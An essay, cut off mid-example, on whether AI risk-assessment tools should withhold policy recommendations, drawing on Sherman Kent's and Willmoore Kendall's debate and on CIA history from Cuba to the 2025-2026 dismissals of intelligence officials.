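# Should AI risk assessors withhold recommendations? Sherman Kent's separation of intelligence from policy as a design

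## Kent's division of labour and Kendall's objection

An assessment tool is an AI system that estimates a risk, or summarizes the evidence about one, for a person who has to make a decision. For example, it may give a judge a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, or a flood authority the odds that a river will top its bank. The tool's designer has to decide whether it should give only a judgement or also a recommendation. A judgement states what is the case or is likely to be, ideally with a probability. A recommendation states which action the decision-maker should take.

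People who estimate risks for governments have argued since the 1940s over whether they should make recommendations. The most influential answer came from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became the CIA's chief estimator. In his separation model, analysts make judgements and may analyse options on request, but do not indicate which one to choose. The political scientist Willmoore Kendall objected almost at once that analysts who worked this way would leave out what leaders most needed. His objection is an early statement of the partnership model, in which analysts work closely with policymakers and shape their analysis around what policy can change.

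### What Kent asked for

Kent left Yale in 1941 for the research branch of what became the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence service. After the war, the branch moved to the State Department, which scattered the analysts among its geographic bureaus, under the officials who made policy there. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who had served under Kent, writes in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent resigned over this in mid-1946. Kent then wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). The CIA called him back to intelligence work in 1950, and from 1952 to 1967 he ran its Office of National Estimates, which wrote the government's formal forecasts.

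Kent's book says that intelligence "is not the formulator of objectives", and that it does not draft policy, make plans or carry out operations. Its job is to keep the people who do this work well informed and to point out awkward facts they have overlooked. If they ask, it may also compare the courses open to them, but "without indicating choice". *The Content of Intelligence*, an undated booklet that condenses the book for CIA training, divides the analyst's part in policy into two stages, an exhaustive study of the situation and then an impartial exploration of every alternative. Kent wanted analysts to examine the options as well as forecast events.

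Writers on intelligence often remember Kent as an advocate of distance. Gary Schmitt traces to Kent's book the idea that good analysis stays away from policymakers, and Zachery Tyson Brown's *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (2020) attributes to Kent "a strict separation" of intelligence from policy. Kent did want separate organisations, but he also wrote that analysts had to be close enough to policy to get "the greatest amount of guidance", and he thought being too far away was a greater danger than being too close. Davis reports this ranking from the book and repeats it in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003). The training booklet calls distance the lesser danger, so some CIA trainees may have learned the ranking in reverse. This looks like a slip, because the booklet then warns that closeness, too, is "not to be readily dismissed", which makes little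 sense unless distance has just been described as the greater danger.

Kent used "guidance" to mean detailed knowledge of the decision. *The Content of Intelligence* compares this to hiring a road contractor. The client shouldn't ask how hard it is to make a road without first naming the two points it will connect, the traffic and the weight of the heaviest vehicle. The contractor comes back with a price that is too high and asks whether two lanes would do, and before long each is making suggestions about the other's business. The booklet also describes a case where guidance failed. The officer in charge of unloading at Algiers during the war had ample data on the port, but he did not know the width of the streets between the docks and the airfield, so he took the wings off the fighter aircraft before shipping them. At least one route was wide enough for planes with their wings on, and the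 analysts could have found this out if they had known he would need it. Similarly, a flood forecast that takes no account of whether its user is planning an evacuation or pricing insurance may well cover the wrong week or the wrong street.

Brown finds the demand for both closeness and distance about as practical as a Zen koan. The two are in tension, but Kent's contractor manages both, since he works for his own firm and still knows the client's plans in detail. Kent likewise wanted to keep analysts under their own administration and to use every available means to make analysts and policymakers familiar with each other's work.

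### Why he kept analysts apart

Kent thought good administration could manage most of the problems of placing analysts close to policymakers, such as a policy office using its analysts for operational work, overloading them with small questions and letting standards diverge between desks. But he saw no remedy for analysts slanting their work to fit what a superior hopes or fears. This is now usually called politicization, a term that also covers analysis slanted towards the analyst's own policy preference.

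Kent argued that a group with a task quickly settles on one course, often before it has the relevant facts. The course becomes the group's "view", then its "position", then its "line", and, with time and some opposition, its policy. Analysts who answer to the same chief sometimes support the policy by supplying facts that fit it. *The Content of Intelligence* gives the example of the British wartime case for attacking Europe through its "soft underbelly" in the south. British intelligence could always prove that the underbelly existed and that every other way in was much harder.

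Kent accepted that independent analysts could still reason badly. Analysts with much the same evidence had split into partisans of Mihailović and of Tito, the rival resistance leaders in Yugoslavia, and he concluded that at least some of them had abandoned reason. He argued only that analysts who do this when they are independent will do it more often when they have a policy boss.

Kent's book contains two rules that are easily confused. The rule on organisation forbids the analyst to work under the person who decides, and the rule on output forbids the analyst to indicate a choice. Nearly everything Kent wrote about slant supports the rule on organisation. An analyst under pressure can bend a forecast as readily as a recommendation, and perhaps less noticeably. Software can follow either rule while breaking the other. A company with no stake in the decision can sell a tool that recommends,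 and a ministry can build a tool that gives only probabilities and tune them to suit the minister.

Kent had other grounds for the rule on output, one of which was a division of knowledge. In Davis's summary, analysts were to supply expertise on the world outside the United States, and people with expertise on American politics would then make the policy. Analysts had only the first kind of expertise, and a sound choice needed both.

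Kent gave the second ground later, in "Estimates and Influence", a 1968 essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He wrote that intelligence officers granted three wishes would ask to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good, and he wanted the wishes kept in that order. Analysts who put influence first come to seem, in the passage Davis quotes, "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that", and lose what influence they had. According to the essay, this happens when estimators near the end of an argument look ahead to the conclusion, see that it will help a policy they oppose, and reweigh the evidence until it supports a more comfortable one. A reader who notices this stops believing them, and so do the people that reader talks to.

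Kent argued from long experience that readers discount a judgement once they suspect that its author wants a particular decision. He may be right, but it does not follow that readers treat an open recommendation, with its reasons stated, as they would treat a disguised one.

The popular picture of a remote Kent fits his later career better than his book. In his last years at the CIA he put more weight on independence and less on guidance. Davis notes that he seemed proud of never having troubled to learn where the leading policymakers stood on a question under estimate, and he warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would begin "to serve power rather than truth". But in his lecture notes of 1971 to 1973, which Davis found among his papers, Kent attributed some failures to too much distance and others to too little. Warnings failed because analysts and officials were too far apart.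 Analysts feared missing something and warned too often, and officials, who knew this, came to ignore them. Kent's remedy was "more talk between the two". Estimates of what an adversary intended failed when analysts and officials were too close and had settled into the same belief, so that neither side noticed the evidence against it. He doubted that this problem had a cure.

### Kendall's printed tape

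Kendall had run the Latin American branch of the CIA's immediate predecessor for about a year before he, too, went to Yale. He reviewed Kent's book in *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), which credits the book with enough description to start a serious public debate. But he was scathing about its substance, and thought American intelligence would improve very little even if Washington accepted all of Kent's criticisms and proposals.

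Kendall objected mainly to the emphasis on prediction. He thought the intelligence agencies had made avoiding surprise their whole purpose since Pearl Harbor, and were even ashamed that they had not told the Secretary of State the day and hour of a revolution in Colombia. In a passage that Davis quotes, Kendall wrote that they treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which the analyst reads out to the planners. But the planners work for a government that is trying to change the course of events, and Kendall wanted analysts to help them do so.

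Kendall's example, given in a footnote, concerns Charles de Gaulle, then out of office in France. An absolute prediction would be "General DeGaulle will come to power this day six months". A contingent prediction would list the factors that will determine whether and when he comes to power, and state how outside action could influence them. An official can do little with the absolute prediction except believe or doubt it, while the contingent one shows where action could affect the outcome. The contingent prediction still makes no recommendation, since it does not address whether the United States should want de Gaulle in power or try to influence the outcome at all. Brown describes contingent prediction as a method for cases in which many variables interact, but omits the point that mattered to Kendall, that somebody can change the variables.

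Kendall also objected to the wall between foreign and domestic matters. Research had to stop at the three-mile limit, the edge of American waters, even when the question under study crossed it. As a result, he complained, intelligence reports never considered any American policy except the one in force, because the alternatives counted as domestic questions. This criticism applies more to Washington's practice than to Kent's text, since Kent let analysts examine alternative courses when a policymaker asked. But in Davis's reading, Kendall did not believe policymakers would ever give guidance unless analysts first offered them more than Kent would allow. Kendall also wanted analysts to inform politically responsible laymen, apparently including the leaders of Congress, whereas Kent's analysts served the officials who planned policy.

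Later writers have treated this disagreement as a major contest. Brown reduces the whole postwar argument over intelligence to Kent and Kendall, with Kent the winner. Davis looked for evidence that such a contest took place and did not find enough. Kent thanked Kendall, among others, in his preface for reading the manuscript, but he made no major change to the chapter on analysts and policymakers across its three drafts, and he did not answer Kendall's review in his later writings. He did keep a torn-out copy of the review, on which he made fun of Kendall's mention of experience as an intelligence "official". Most people who debated intelligence in those years argued about which agencies should exist. Davis concludes that Kendall spoke for hardly anyone but himself, and Anthony Olcott (2009), in *Revisiting the Legacy*, likewise finds that Kendall's ideas had little influence then, though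 they look prescient now. The CIA's long attachment to Kent is therefore weak evidence that he was right, because nobody had weighed the two designs against each other.

### Five forms of output

An example makes the disagreement between Kent and Kendall easier to see. Suppose a storm is coming and a river district has an assessment tool. The district has time to release water from an upstream reservoir, to make room for the rain, or to raise a low stretch of the levee with sandbags, but not both. It can also wait. The tool's output could take any of five forms.

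| Form of output | What the district receives |
|---|---|
| Probability of an event | The river has a 13% chance of topping the levee this week. |
| Probability under each option | The chance is 20% if the district waits, 15% with sandbags and 6% with a release of water. |
| Opportunity analysis | The district can change two of the things that decide whether the town floods: the level of the reservoir when the storm arrives, and the height of the low stretch. The reservoir matters more, but only if the release starts within 36 hours. |
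| Ranked options | Release first, sandbags second, waiting third. |
| Single recommendation | Open the reservoir gates today. |

The 13% in the first row depends on a guess about what the district will do. It is correct if the district is as likely to release water as to wait, since it is half of 20% plus half of 6%. If an official reads 13%, finds it tolerable and therefore waits, the probability is actually 20%. This arithmetic gives some support to Kendall's complaint about the tape. When the reader of a forecast can affect the outcome, any single probability includes an assumption about what the reader will do, and forecasters usually leave that assumption unstated.

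Kent's rule clearly allows analysts to estimate the probability of an event, and he preferred odds expressed as numbers. It also allows them to estimate the probability under each option, provided the policymaker has asked for the comparison. Opportunity analysis is a little harder to classify. It means analysing the factors that a government or other decision-maker could influence to reach its goals, without saying which action to take. Davis treats it as the modern descendant of Kendall's doctrine. Yet in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, Davis (2002) presents Kent's own code using a list that a later CIA training head drew up, and the list includes help with "seizing policy opportunities". It has analysts identify and evaluate the alternatives while the clients "recommend and choose". On that reading, Kent allows opportunity analysis too, though the wording is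 his successors'.

Ranking the options breaks the rule because it requires dollar values that the forecasts do not contain. In the flood case, suppose a flood would cost the town $50 million, sandbagging costs half a million, and the released water would have been worth $4 million to farmers in the summer. The expected cost of a release is then $7 million (6% of 50, plus 4), against $8 million for sandbags and $10 million for waiting. If the water is worth $6 million instead, the release costs $9 million and ranks below sandbags, although the probabilities have not changed. The tool may forecast the river better than anyone in the district can, but the value of the water has to come from somewhere else, and people in the district will disagree about it. A list ordered by flood risk alone would only be the second row of the table, sorted, so Kent could not object to it, though a hurried official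 might well mistake it for advice. A single recommendation relies on the same dollar values as the full ranking and shows even less of them.

Kendall's preferences start further down the table. The bare probability is what he called absolute prediction, which he attacked. He asked for opportunity analysis almost word for word, and his complaint that reports ignored alternative American policies amounts to a demand for the probability under each option. It is less certain whether he also wanted rankings and recommendations, since his de Gaulle example stops before them. But Davis thinks Kendall's analysts would have worked on solutions as much as on problems, and likens their role to that of the regional directors on the National Security Council staff, who work inside the policy process. People in that position can hardly avoid making recommendations.

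The two doctrines therefore overlap in the middle of the table, at the probability under each option and opportunity analysis. Working analysts seem to find both useful. An insider's account in War on the Rocks says the best services to policymakers include estimating how foreign actors would respond to a given choice and explaining what leverage the government has. Within the overlap, Kent and Kendall differ mostly on whether the analyst should wait to be asked. Kent's analyst compares the options on request, while Kendall's lists the available levers unprompted, on the theory that an official who does not know a lever exists will never ask about it. In an assessment tool, this difference becomes a default setting that determines whether the tool lists levers without being asked.

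Neither of the shared forms rules out steering, which means changing what a decision-maker chooses by some means other than accurately informing them. The flood tool's opportunity analysis lists the reservoir and the levee but not evacuating the low streets, which would not affect the river but might save the most lives. If the district never thinks of evacuation, the list has shaped the decision as surely as the soft underbelly did, without breaking Kent's rule.

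## What happened when analysts kept out of policy and when they did not

Kent thought that analysts who cared most about being believed would often gain influence too. His own office is a good test of this, because it followed much the same rules under presidents who treated it very differently.

### From Eisenhower's meetings to Kennedy's

The briefing books for President Eisenhower's regular National Security Council meetings routinely included the relevant National Intelligence Estimate, which Kent's office wrote on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. Davis points out that officials who were about to argue a case before the president therefore had good reason to know what was in the estimate and to tell the analysts what they knew. Senior officials also knew each other. The CIA's director was the Secretary of State's brother, and for part of the 1950s the CIA's head of analysis shared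 a car to work with the head of the State Department's planning staff, whom he knew from law school. The analysts worked in a separate organisation but were in constant touch with policymakers, much as Kent's book had recommended.

President Kennedy improvised policy more than Eisenhower had, and the analysts' work often arrived too late to matter. Ray Cline, who ran CIA analysis in the 1960s, compared policymaking under Eisenhower to football, with a play for the analysts in every huddle, and under Kennedy to basketball, where the players never stop moving. The CIA also moved from central Washington to the Virginia suburbs. In *Estimative Intelligence*, Ford (1993), a former staff chief of Kent's office, thinks the new officials had less reason to trust the estimators because they did not know them personally. He also blames the estimators for taking on weaker recruits, resisting new ideas,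 and writing texts so marked by bargaining between agencies that readers complained of being served porridge.

In these years, some of Kent's colleagues resisted his move away from seeking guidance. Cline wanted short memoranda that answered officials' immediate questions, and he gave a deputy, Chester Cooper, the job of "policy support". But Davis believes that most CIA analysts of the 1960s and 1970s sided with Kent and assumed that good work would get attention on its own, which often didn't happen. The office had never made recommendations, so they cannot explain why it lost its readers.

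### Cuba

In September 1962 Kent's office had to judge the purpose of a Soviet military build-up in Cuba. The analysts concluded that it was defensive and that the Soviets would probably not put offensive missiles on the island. They had no evidence of such missiles, and they reasoned that the Soviets had not stationed strategic weapons abroad before and had avoided direct confrontations where the United States was much stronger.

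John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence and Kent's boss, disagreed. He suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba were there to protect something more valuable. He was away when the office finished the estimate, but he set its conclusion aside and pressed for U-2 spy plane flights. In October, one of the planes photographed the missile sites.

In his later lectures Kent called Cuba the best example of analysts and officials sharing a mistaken belief. After the crisis he asked four of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had believed in September, and, according to the lecture notes and letter that Davis found, all four had agreed with the estimate. On this account the analysts went wrong without any pressure, and working in separate buildings did not protect them. Similarly, in 1950 General MacArthur was certain that China would not enter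 the Korean War in force, and Ford thinks his certainty influenced the analysts in Washington. On 24 November the analysts called the evidence of a full Chinese offensive inconclusive, and about 30 Chinese divisions attacked the next day.

Kent gave McCone little credit, calling his view an intuition and saying that intuition without support "doesn't make converts". But McCone could be right about the flights even if he was wrong about Soviet intentions. Kent equated "probable" with odds of about three to one, so on his scale "probably not" left roughly one chance in four that missiles were coming. A flight risked a plane and a diplomatic row, but missing the missiles could have been catastrophic, so even someone who accepted the analysts' odds could have wanted the flights.

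Kent complained in the same lectures that readers soon forget the odds and treat an estimate as a yes or a no. His rule probably would not have stopped the analysts from asking for more photographs, since requesting evidence leaves the policy open. An assessment tool that withholds recommendations could similarly report that an estimate is uncertain and that an easy check would settle the question.

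### Vietnam, Nixon and Kissinger

McCone also gave policy advice. In early April 1965, as President Johnson was allowing American ground troops to go on the offensive in South Vietnam, McCone sent the senior officials involved a memorandum that both assessed the current plan and recommended changing it. He wrote that the bombing of North Vietnam was too light to change its leaders' minds, and warned that unless the United States bombed much harder, its troops would be stuck in a jungle war they could not win. Johnson sent the troops without the heavier bombing McCone wanted, and McCone left office at the end of the month.

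McCone's advice may have made a poor relationship with Johnson worse, but it can't have caused the earlier neglect. Johnson had stopped seeing him regularly long before the memorandum, and McCone had already said he wanted to leave. So although this looks like what Kent warned about, an intelligence chief becoming one more unwanted voice on policy, the timing doesn't fit very well.

Analysts who made no recommendations about Vietnam had little more success. Ford rates their estimates on Indochina as remarkably good, citing the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. The Pentagon Papers found that the intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned policymakers that their goals were out of reach or likely to provoke a costly response. Officials were usually more optimistic, and at times they pressed the analysts to "get on the team". The analysts and the director who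 recommended a policy all brought bad news about the war, which probably explains their reception better than whether they made recommendations.

The neglect grew worse after Richard Nixon became president in 1969. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, distrusted the CIA's analysts and bypassed them. When Kissinger became Secretary of State, the department's own intelligence analysts worked close to him and knew American policy better than the CIA's did, but Davis reports that Kissinger thought little of them too. So working near the policymaker did not get analysts listened to either.

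Nixon and Kissinger had some reason to complain. According to Ford, the estimators of the 1960s and early 1970s had underestimated the supplies reaching communist forces in Vietnam through Cambodia and, more seriously, the pace of the Soviet strategic weapons programme.

In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, abolished the Office of National Estimates and replaced its board with about a dozen National Intelligence Officers. Each covered a region or subject, and Colby expected them to spend time with policymakers. Ford credits the new officers with many excellent papers but finds that they had no more influence than their predecessors, because the White House still disdained estimates. They also failed to produce any useful estimate of Iran before the Shah fell in 1979. Closer contact alone did not win over the White House, but this was not a clean test, because the officers had no drafting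 staff of their own and Congress was investigating the CIA for part of the period.

### Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts had to judge whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a question that mattered greatly to the Bush administration. In an October 2002 estimate, the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear part. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

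The other question was whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. CIA analysts had reports of contacts but did not see the close alliance that some Pentagon officials saw. The officials kept challenging them, and the dispute reached the newspapers. The dispute prompted Davis (2003) to advise analysts, in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, on how to respond. Davis considers such disputes normal and tells analysts to take the substance of the criticism seriously. In his view, officials may ask analysts to re-examine the evidence, request a follow-up paper or change the question, but analysts who check their work and reach the same conclusion have a duty to stand by it.

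Davis also describes how officials can raise or lower the standard of proof. William Casey, a former CIA director, had told analysts studying Soviet support for terrorism that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which keeps a suspicion alive however little evidence turns up. When another analyst had reliable evidence of a development that undermined an administration's policy, an official replied that it wouldn't win a murder conviction in an American court. Each remark is fair by itself, but if officials send back only the judgements they dislike, analysts will correct the mistakes in those and leave the mistakes in the welcome ones. The analysis as a whole will then favour the policy, even though nobody has asked for a false conclusion.

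That may be part of what happened with Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. A presidential commission agreed in 2005, but added that the analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Officials challenged the analysts more openly over Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. The analysts largely kept to their judgement there, and the September 11 commission later found no working alliance between the two. Their worse mistake was about the weapons, where their conclusion suited the administration.

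Formal separation did not prevent pressure. The CIA's analysts did not work for the Pentagon, and their estimate did not recommend war or peace, but they still had to defend an unwelcome judgement repeatedly. Separation may have helped them stand by it, since an analyst whose promotion depended on the officials asking the questions would presumably have found that harder.

### Dismissals and revocations in 2025 and 2026

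Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies in 2004, partly because of the Iraq failure. It placed a Director of National Intelligence over them and required an ombudsman to whom analysts could report politicisation. The National Intelligence Council, the successor to Kent's office, now works under that director, whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) accuse the second Trump administration of turning the director's office against its own analysts. Both are former officials, and Curlee has a personal stake. She has written in Lawfare that the White House purged her in 2025. News reports confirm much of their account, but not every detail.

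Curlee and Feinberg's first example appears to be wrong on one point. They write that on its first day the administration revoked the clearances of 50 former intelligence officers who had spoken about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The president's order concerned a letter signed during the 2020 campaign that likened the story of Hunter Biden's laptop to Russian disinformation, as the Australian outlet 2LT also reports. The administration accused the signers of interfering in the election. They had already left government and were using their professional authority to support a public claim, so the episode is weak evidence of how officials treat working analysts. Curlee and Feinberg also list the firing of more than a hundred officers over a group chat in February 2025. In that case the director, Tulsi Gabbard, objected to sexually explicit messages, not to an intelligence estimate.

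In 2025, the Trump administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans, claiming that Venezuela's government was coordinating with the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council found no such coordination. After its memo became public, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, in May. Each had more than 25 years of experience. Lillis reports in *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* that a spokesman confirmed the firings to CNN. Gabbard's office told reporters that the two had opposed Trump and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, but it offered no examples, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Curlee and Feinberg write that Gabbard's chief of staff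 had pressed Collins to "rethink" the assessment and that Collins refused. The New York Times reported that month that the same aide had asked in emails for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president.

The council had followed Kent's rule on output by giving a judgement about a gang and a foreign government without recommending for or against deportations. But the administration's legal case depended on the opposite judgement, so the finding damaged the policy as much as an open objection would have. Withholding a recommendation does little to protect an analyst when the decision depends on the disputed facts. The same would be true of an assessment tool, which its owner could retune or replace with much less publicity than the firing of two senior officials.

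In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them in her announcement of politicizing intelligence, mishandling information and breaking professional standards. She argued that the agencies must uphold the Constitution and focus on Americans' safety and freedom (Washington Times, 2025). Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has sued the administration, called the move further proof of politicization and argued that publishing the names broke privacy law, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025). In The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet*, one of the 37 describes learning of the decision from a friend, after 41 years in intelligence. The writer had no social media accounts and had posted no political commentary. This is one person's testimony, but Gabbard made the same charges against everyone on the list,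 so outsiders could not tell from the announcement what each person had supposedly slanted.

In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the previous decade that he considered politically biased, and the agency published redacted versions of three. *CIA retracts, revises 19 past intelligence assessments deemed politically biased* (Stimson, 2026) lists the subjects of those three as extremism among white women, attacks on LGBT activists in the Middle East and Africa, and the pandemic's effect on access to birth control in poor countries. The security scholar Daniel Byman replied in Lawfare that the administration's own political agenda lay behind the withdrawals. Both sides could be partly right, since analysts can slant a report and a later director can single it out because its subject is unwelcome. In his 2003 paper,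 Davis had asked anyone alleging politicization to show distorted facts or judgements, which readers can look for only in the three published reports.

In June 2026 Gabbard's temporary successor, Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, began a large reduction in staff. The administration's stated reason was the office's size, and Trump had asked for the "needed downsizing of the office" (ABC News, *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say*, 2026). Curlee and Feinberg write that Pulte dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff, but some of them may have been sent back to the agencies that had lent them. That happened to most of the people removed in the first days, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026), and a source said the reason was that they had no tasks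 or outdated ones.

On 28 July Pulte announced that he would cut ODNI staff by 30% (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as permanent director the same day, by 51 votes to 47 (ABC News, 2026, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*). Cuts this large may well weaken analysis, but they are poorer evidence than the firing of Collins that anyone was punished for a particular judgement.

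The formal arrangements hardly changed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* observes that the administration removed people and reorganised offices while the related laws stayed the same. The ombudsman still existed but, as Curlee and Feinberg point out, answered to the leaders who might apply the pressure. Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026) argues that intelligence officers are learning from the firings and revocations to keep quiet. This is plausible but hard to measure, because an analyst who decides not to write something leaves no record of it.

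### How much the cases can prove

Writers remember these few cases because something went badly wrong or somebody powerful lost his temper, and a history of such crises would leave out most of the quieter successes. The routine work looks better. In 1975 Senator Frank Church, then leading a hostile investigation of the CIA, said that in 25 years no important new Soviet weapon had appeared without advance notice in the estimates. Ford quotes him and adds that the estimators had at first exaggerated Soviet production of bombers and missiles.

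Personalities also confuse the comparison. Eisenhower differed from Kennedy in far more than his use of estimates, and Kissinger might have ignored analysts under any arrangement. Comparing analysts who studied the same question at the same time for different bosses would be more informative. The armed services came close to this in the 1950s and 1960s. Kent found it hard to separate the Air Force's high estimates of Soviet bombers from its wish for a large fleet of its own. Army analysts were willing to believe that a major war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, and such a war would have required a large army. Each service's estimates tended to support its own budget. Kent had a stake in the matter because his office competed with theirs, but the pattern supports his view that analysts should not work for the people whose plans depend on the answer.

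We can learn much less from these cases about whether analysts should make recommendations. Kent's estimators, the analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate and Collins's council all withheld them, and of the people described here only McCone clearly made one to a president's senior advisers. The experience of those who withheld recommendations shows that doing so is not enough to stop pressure or to get policymakers to listen, but we can't tell from it whether they would have fared better or worse if they had said what they thought the government should do.

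## The case for partnership, from the officials who use intelligence

### Gates's reforms

Robert Gates worked on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s, when the White House ignored much of what the CIA's analysts wrote. He came to think that the analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own, and he tried to change this when he ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986. He wanted analysts to state in every assessment, at a minimum, what their main judgements implied for American policy, and ideally to point out an opportunity or a threat facing the officials who would read it. Gates argued that analysts could do this only if they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and knew what the United States was trying to achieve, how the policy process worked and who took part in it.

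Neither demand required a recommendation. An analyst who expects a friendly government to lose an election can add that its successor would probably close an American air base, and leave officials to decide what to do. Gates was asking for much of what Kent had called guidance. He also wanted analysts to share some of Kendall's interest in what policy could change.

Many analysts resisted. In those years Davis taught a course on intelligence successes and failures, which Gates and the CIA's director, William Casey, had commissioned. His students, who were experienced analysts and first-line supervisors, regularly cited Kent as a reason to keep their distance from policymakers. Davis thinks many analysts preferred the work they already knew. But they also had a serious worry that people who learn what an official hopes to hear will start to supply it. They were citing Kent's later views. When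 he published his book in 1949, Kent would have found it hard to object to analysts learning American objectives.

By 1992, according to Davis, analysts were writing far more memoranda at officials' request and briefing officials more often in person. But analysts still did not often point out which parts of a situation the United States could influence.

### What a busy official read

Davis's *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis* describes in detail what one official wanted, based on interviews with Robert Blackwill between 1991 and 1993. Blackwill was in charge of European and Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff in 1989 and 1990, while communist rule was collapsing in Eastern Europe. He was often at his desk from seven in the morning until ten at night. He read newspapers, diplomatic cables and many drafts of policy papers, but in two years he did not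 read a single National Intelligence Estimate. He knew of no colleague who did, apart from Gates, who by then was also on the staff. Blackwill skipped the estimates because he could get his work done just as well without them, and he did not complain that they were wrong.

In 1987 he had told a class of CIA managers that their papers were "nonadhesive", because people unaware of his aims could hardly help him achieve them. After he had spent weeks shaping the agenda for a visit to Washington by the German foreign minister, the CIA would send him a memorandum on what the minister wanted from it. He knew much less about German, French or Italian domestic politics, and the CIA's European analysts told him what he wanted to know about the pressures his counterparts were under at home. When he travelled in Europe, they worked late into the night so that a cable written only for him would arrive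 first thing in the morning.

Blackwill also asked the analysts how a European government would respond to initiatives the president was considering. Kent had allowed this kind of comparison when a policymaker asked for it. Blackwill hesitated to put such requests in writing because he feared leaks. An official might be just as reluctant to type an unannounced plan into an assessment tool that records every question.

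Blackwill did not want the analysts' opinion of what the policy should be. When intelligence officers started to recommend one, he said, "I pushed them back". But once the policy was settled, he asked for their advice on tactics and thought they were good at giving it. Advice on tactics is still a recommendation, since it tells the official which action to take. Blackwill let analysts recommend means but not ends, whereas Kent's rule made no exception for means.

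Blackwill also preferred the CIA's analysts because he thought the State Department's intelligence bureau worked for the Secretary of State. He trusted the CIA not to sink his ideas by leaking them to the press. His close partnership with the analysts therefore depended partly on their working for a separate organisation with no policy of its own to defend.

Paul Wolfowitz, who was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 1989 to 1993, criticised separation more directly. He told Davis, in *The Challenge of Managing Uncertainty*, that the "artificial separation" of intelligence and policy made both worse. In the 1980s, as the State Department official responsible for East Asia, he had held regular informal meetings at which analysts and policy officials exchanged information and worked through tactical alternatives. He gave the good relations between the two groups much of the credit for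 how the United States managed the Philippines' peaceful transition from the Marcos dictatorship to democracy. It also helped that the three main policy officials agreed on American goals. Yet Wolfowitz, too, wanted analysts to inform the decision, not "supplant it". He asked them for evidence and an open account of their disagreements more than for conclusions.

The interviews are good evidence of demand for close contact with analysts, especially since Blackwill ignored the estimates and kept asking for the briefings. But they can't show that closer contact led to better decisions. Both men judged analysts largely by how much they helped officials carry out a policy, and an official with a bad policy would be grateful for the same help. Blackwill said that closeness had made his analysts franker, and he contrasted them with the analysts accused of writing to please policymakers in widespread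 press reports during Gates's 1991 confirmation hearings. He may be right about his own analysts, but an official is badly placed to notice what they have left out. Analysts may also experience closeness differently from officials. In 2002, when Wolfowitz was Deputy Secretary of Defense, Pentagon officials kept challenging the CIA's judgement on Iraq and al-Qaeda.

Dozens of later interviews with former policymakers reinforced these views, according to the introduction to the CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), a collection of articles from its journal. The foreword, by a former senior manager of CIA analysis, lists among the controversies of the day the charge that intelligence had moved too close to policymakers. The additional interviews are stronger evidence that officials want contact, but none of them includes a comparison of decisions made with and without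 close support.

### Opportunity analysis on one example

Advocates of partnership most often ask for opportunity analysis. The National Strategy Information Center, a private research group in Washington, defined this as help in identifying opportunities to advance American interests, the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders and movements, the factors that the United States can influence, and the likely results of a given American action. Doug MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout, who studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses to help the coach plan the game rather than to predict the score.

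In *Basic Truths for Policymakers and Intelligence Officers*, McLaughlin (2009), a former acting director of the CIA, imagines an official trying to end a costly war while one side refuses to compromise. He thinks an analyst may properly point out what would change that side's mind, such as a concession, the intervention of a third party or new wording in a document.

Suppose the president has decided to seek a ceasefire in a border war, but the winning government will not sign one. The analyst takes that goal as given and begins by working out why the government refuses. Perhaps its leader fears that his generals will overthrow him if he gives up a captured town, and expects the enemy to use a ceasefire to rearm.

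The analyst then separates what the United States can influence from what it can't. It can do little about the generals, but it could propose wording that makes the withdrawal less humiliating, offer monitors to watch for rearmament, or ask the neighbouring country that supplies the leader's fuel to threaten to cut off supplies.

Next the analyst estimates the effect of each action. The chance that the leader signs within three months might be 15% if the United States does nothing new, 20% with the new wording, 35% with monitors and 60% with the fuel threat. The analyst also describes the side effects. The neighbour would probably want American sanctions lifted in return, and if it had to carry out the threat, hospitals would lose power.

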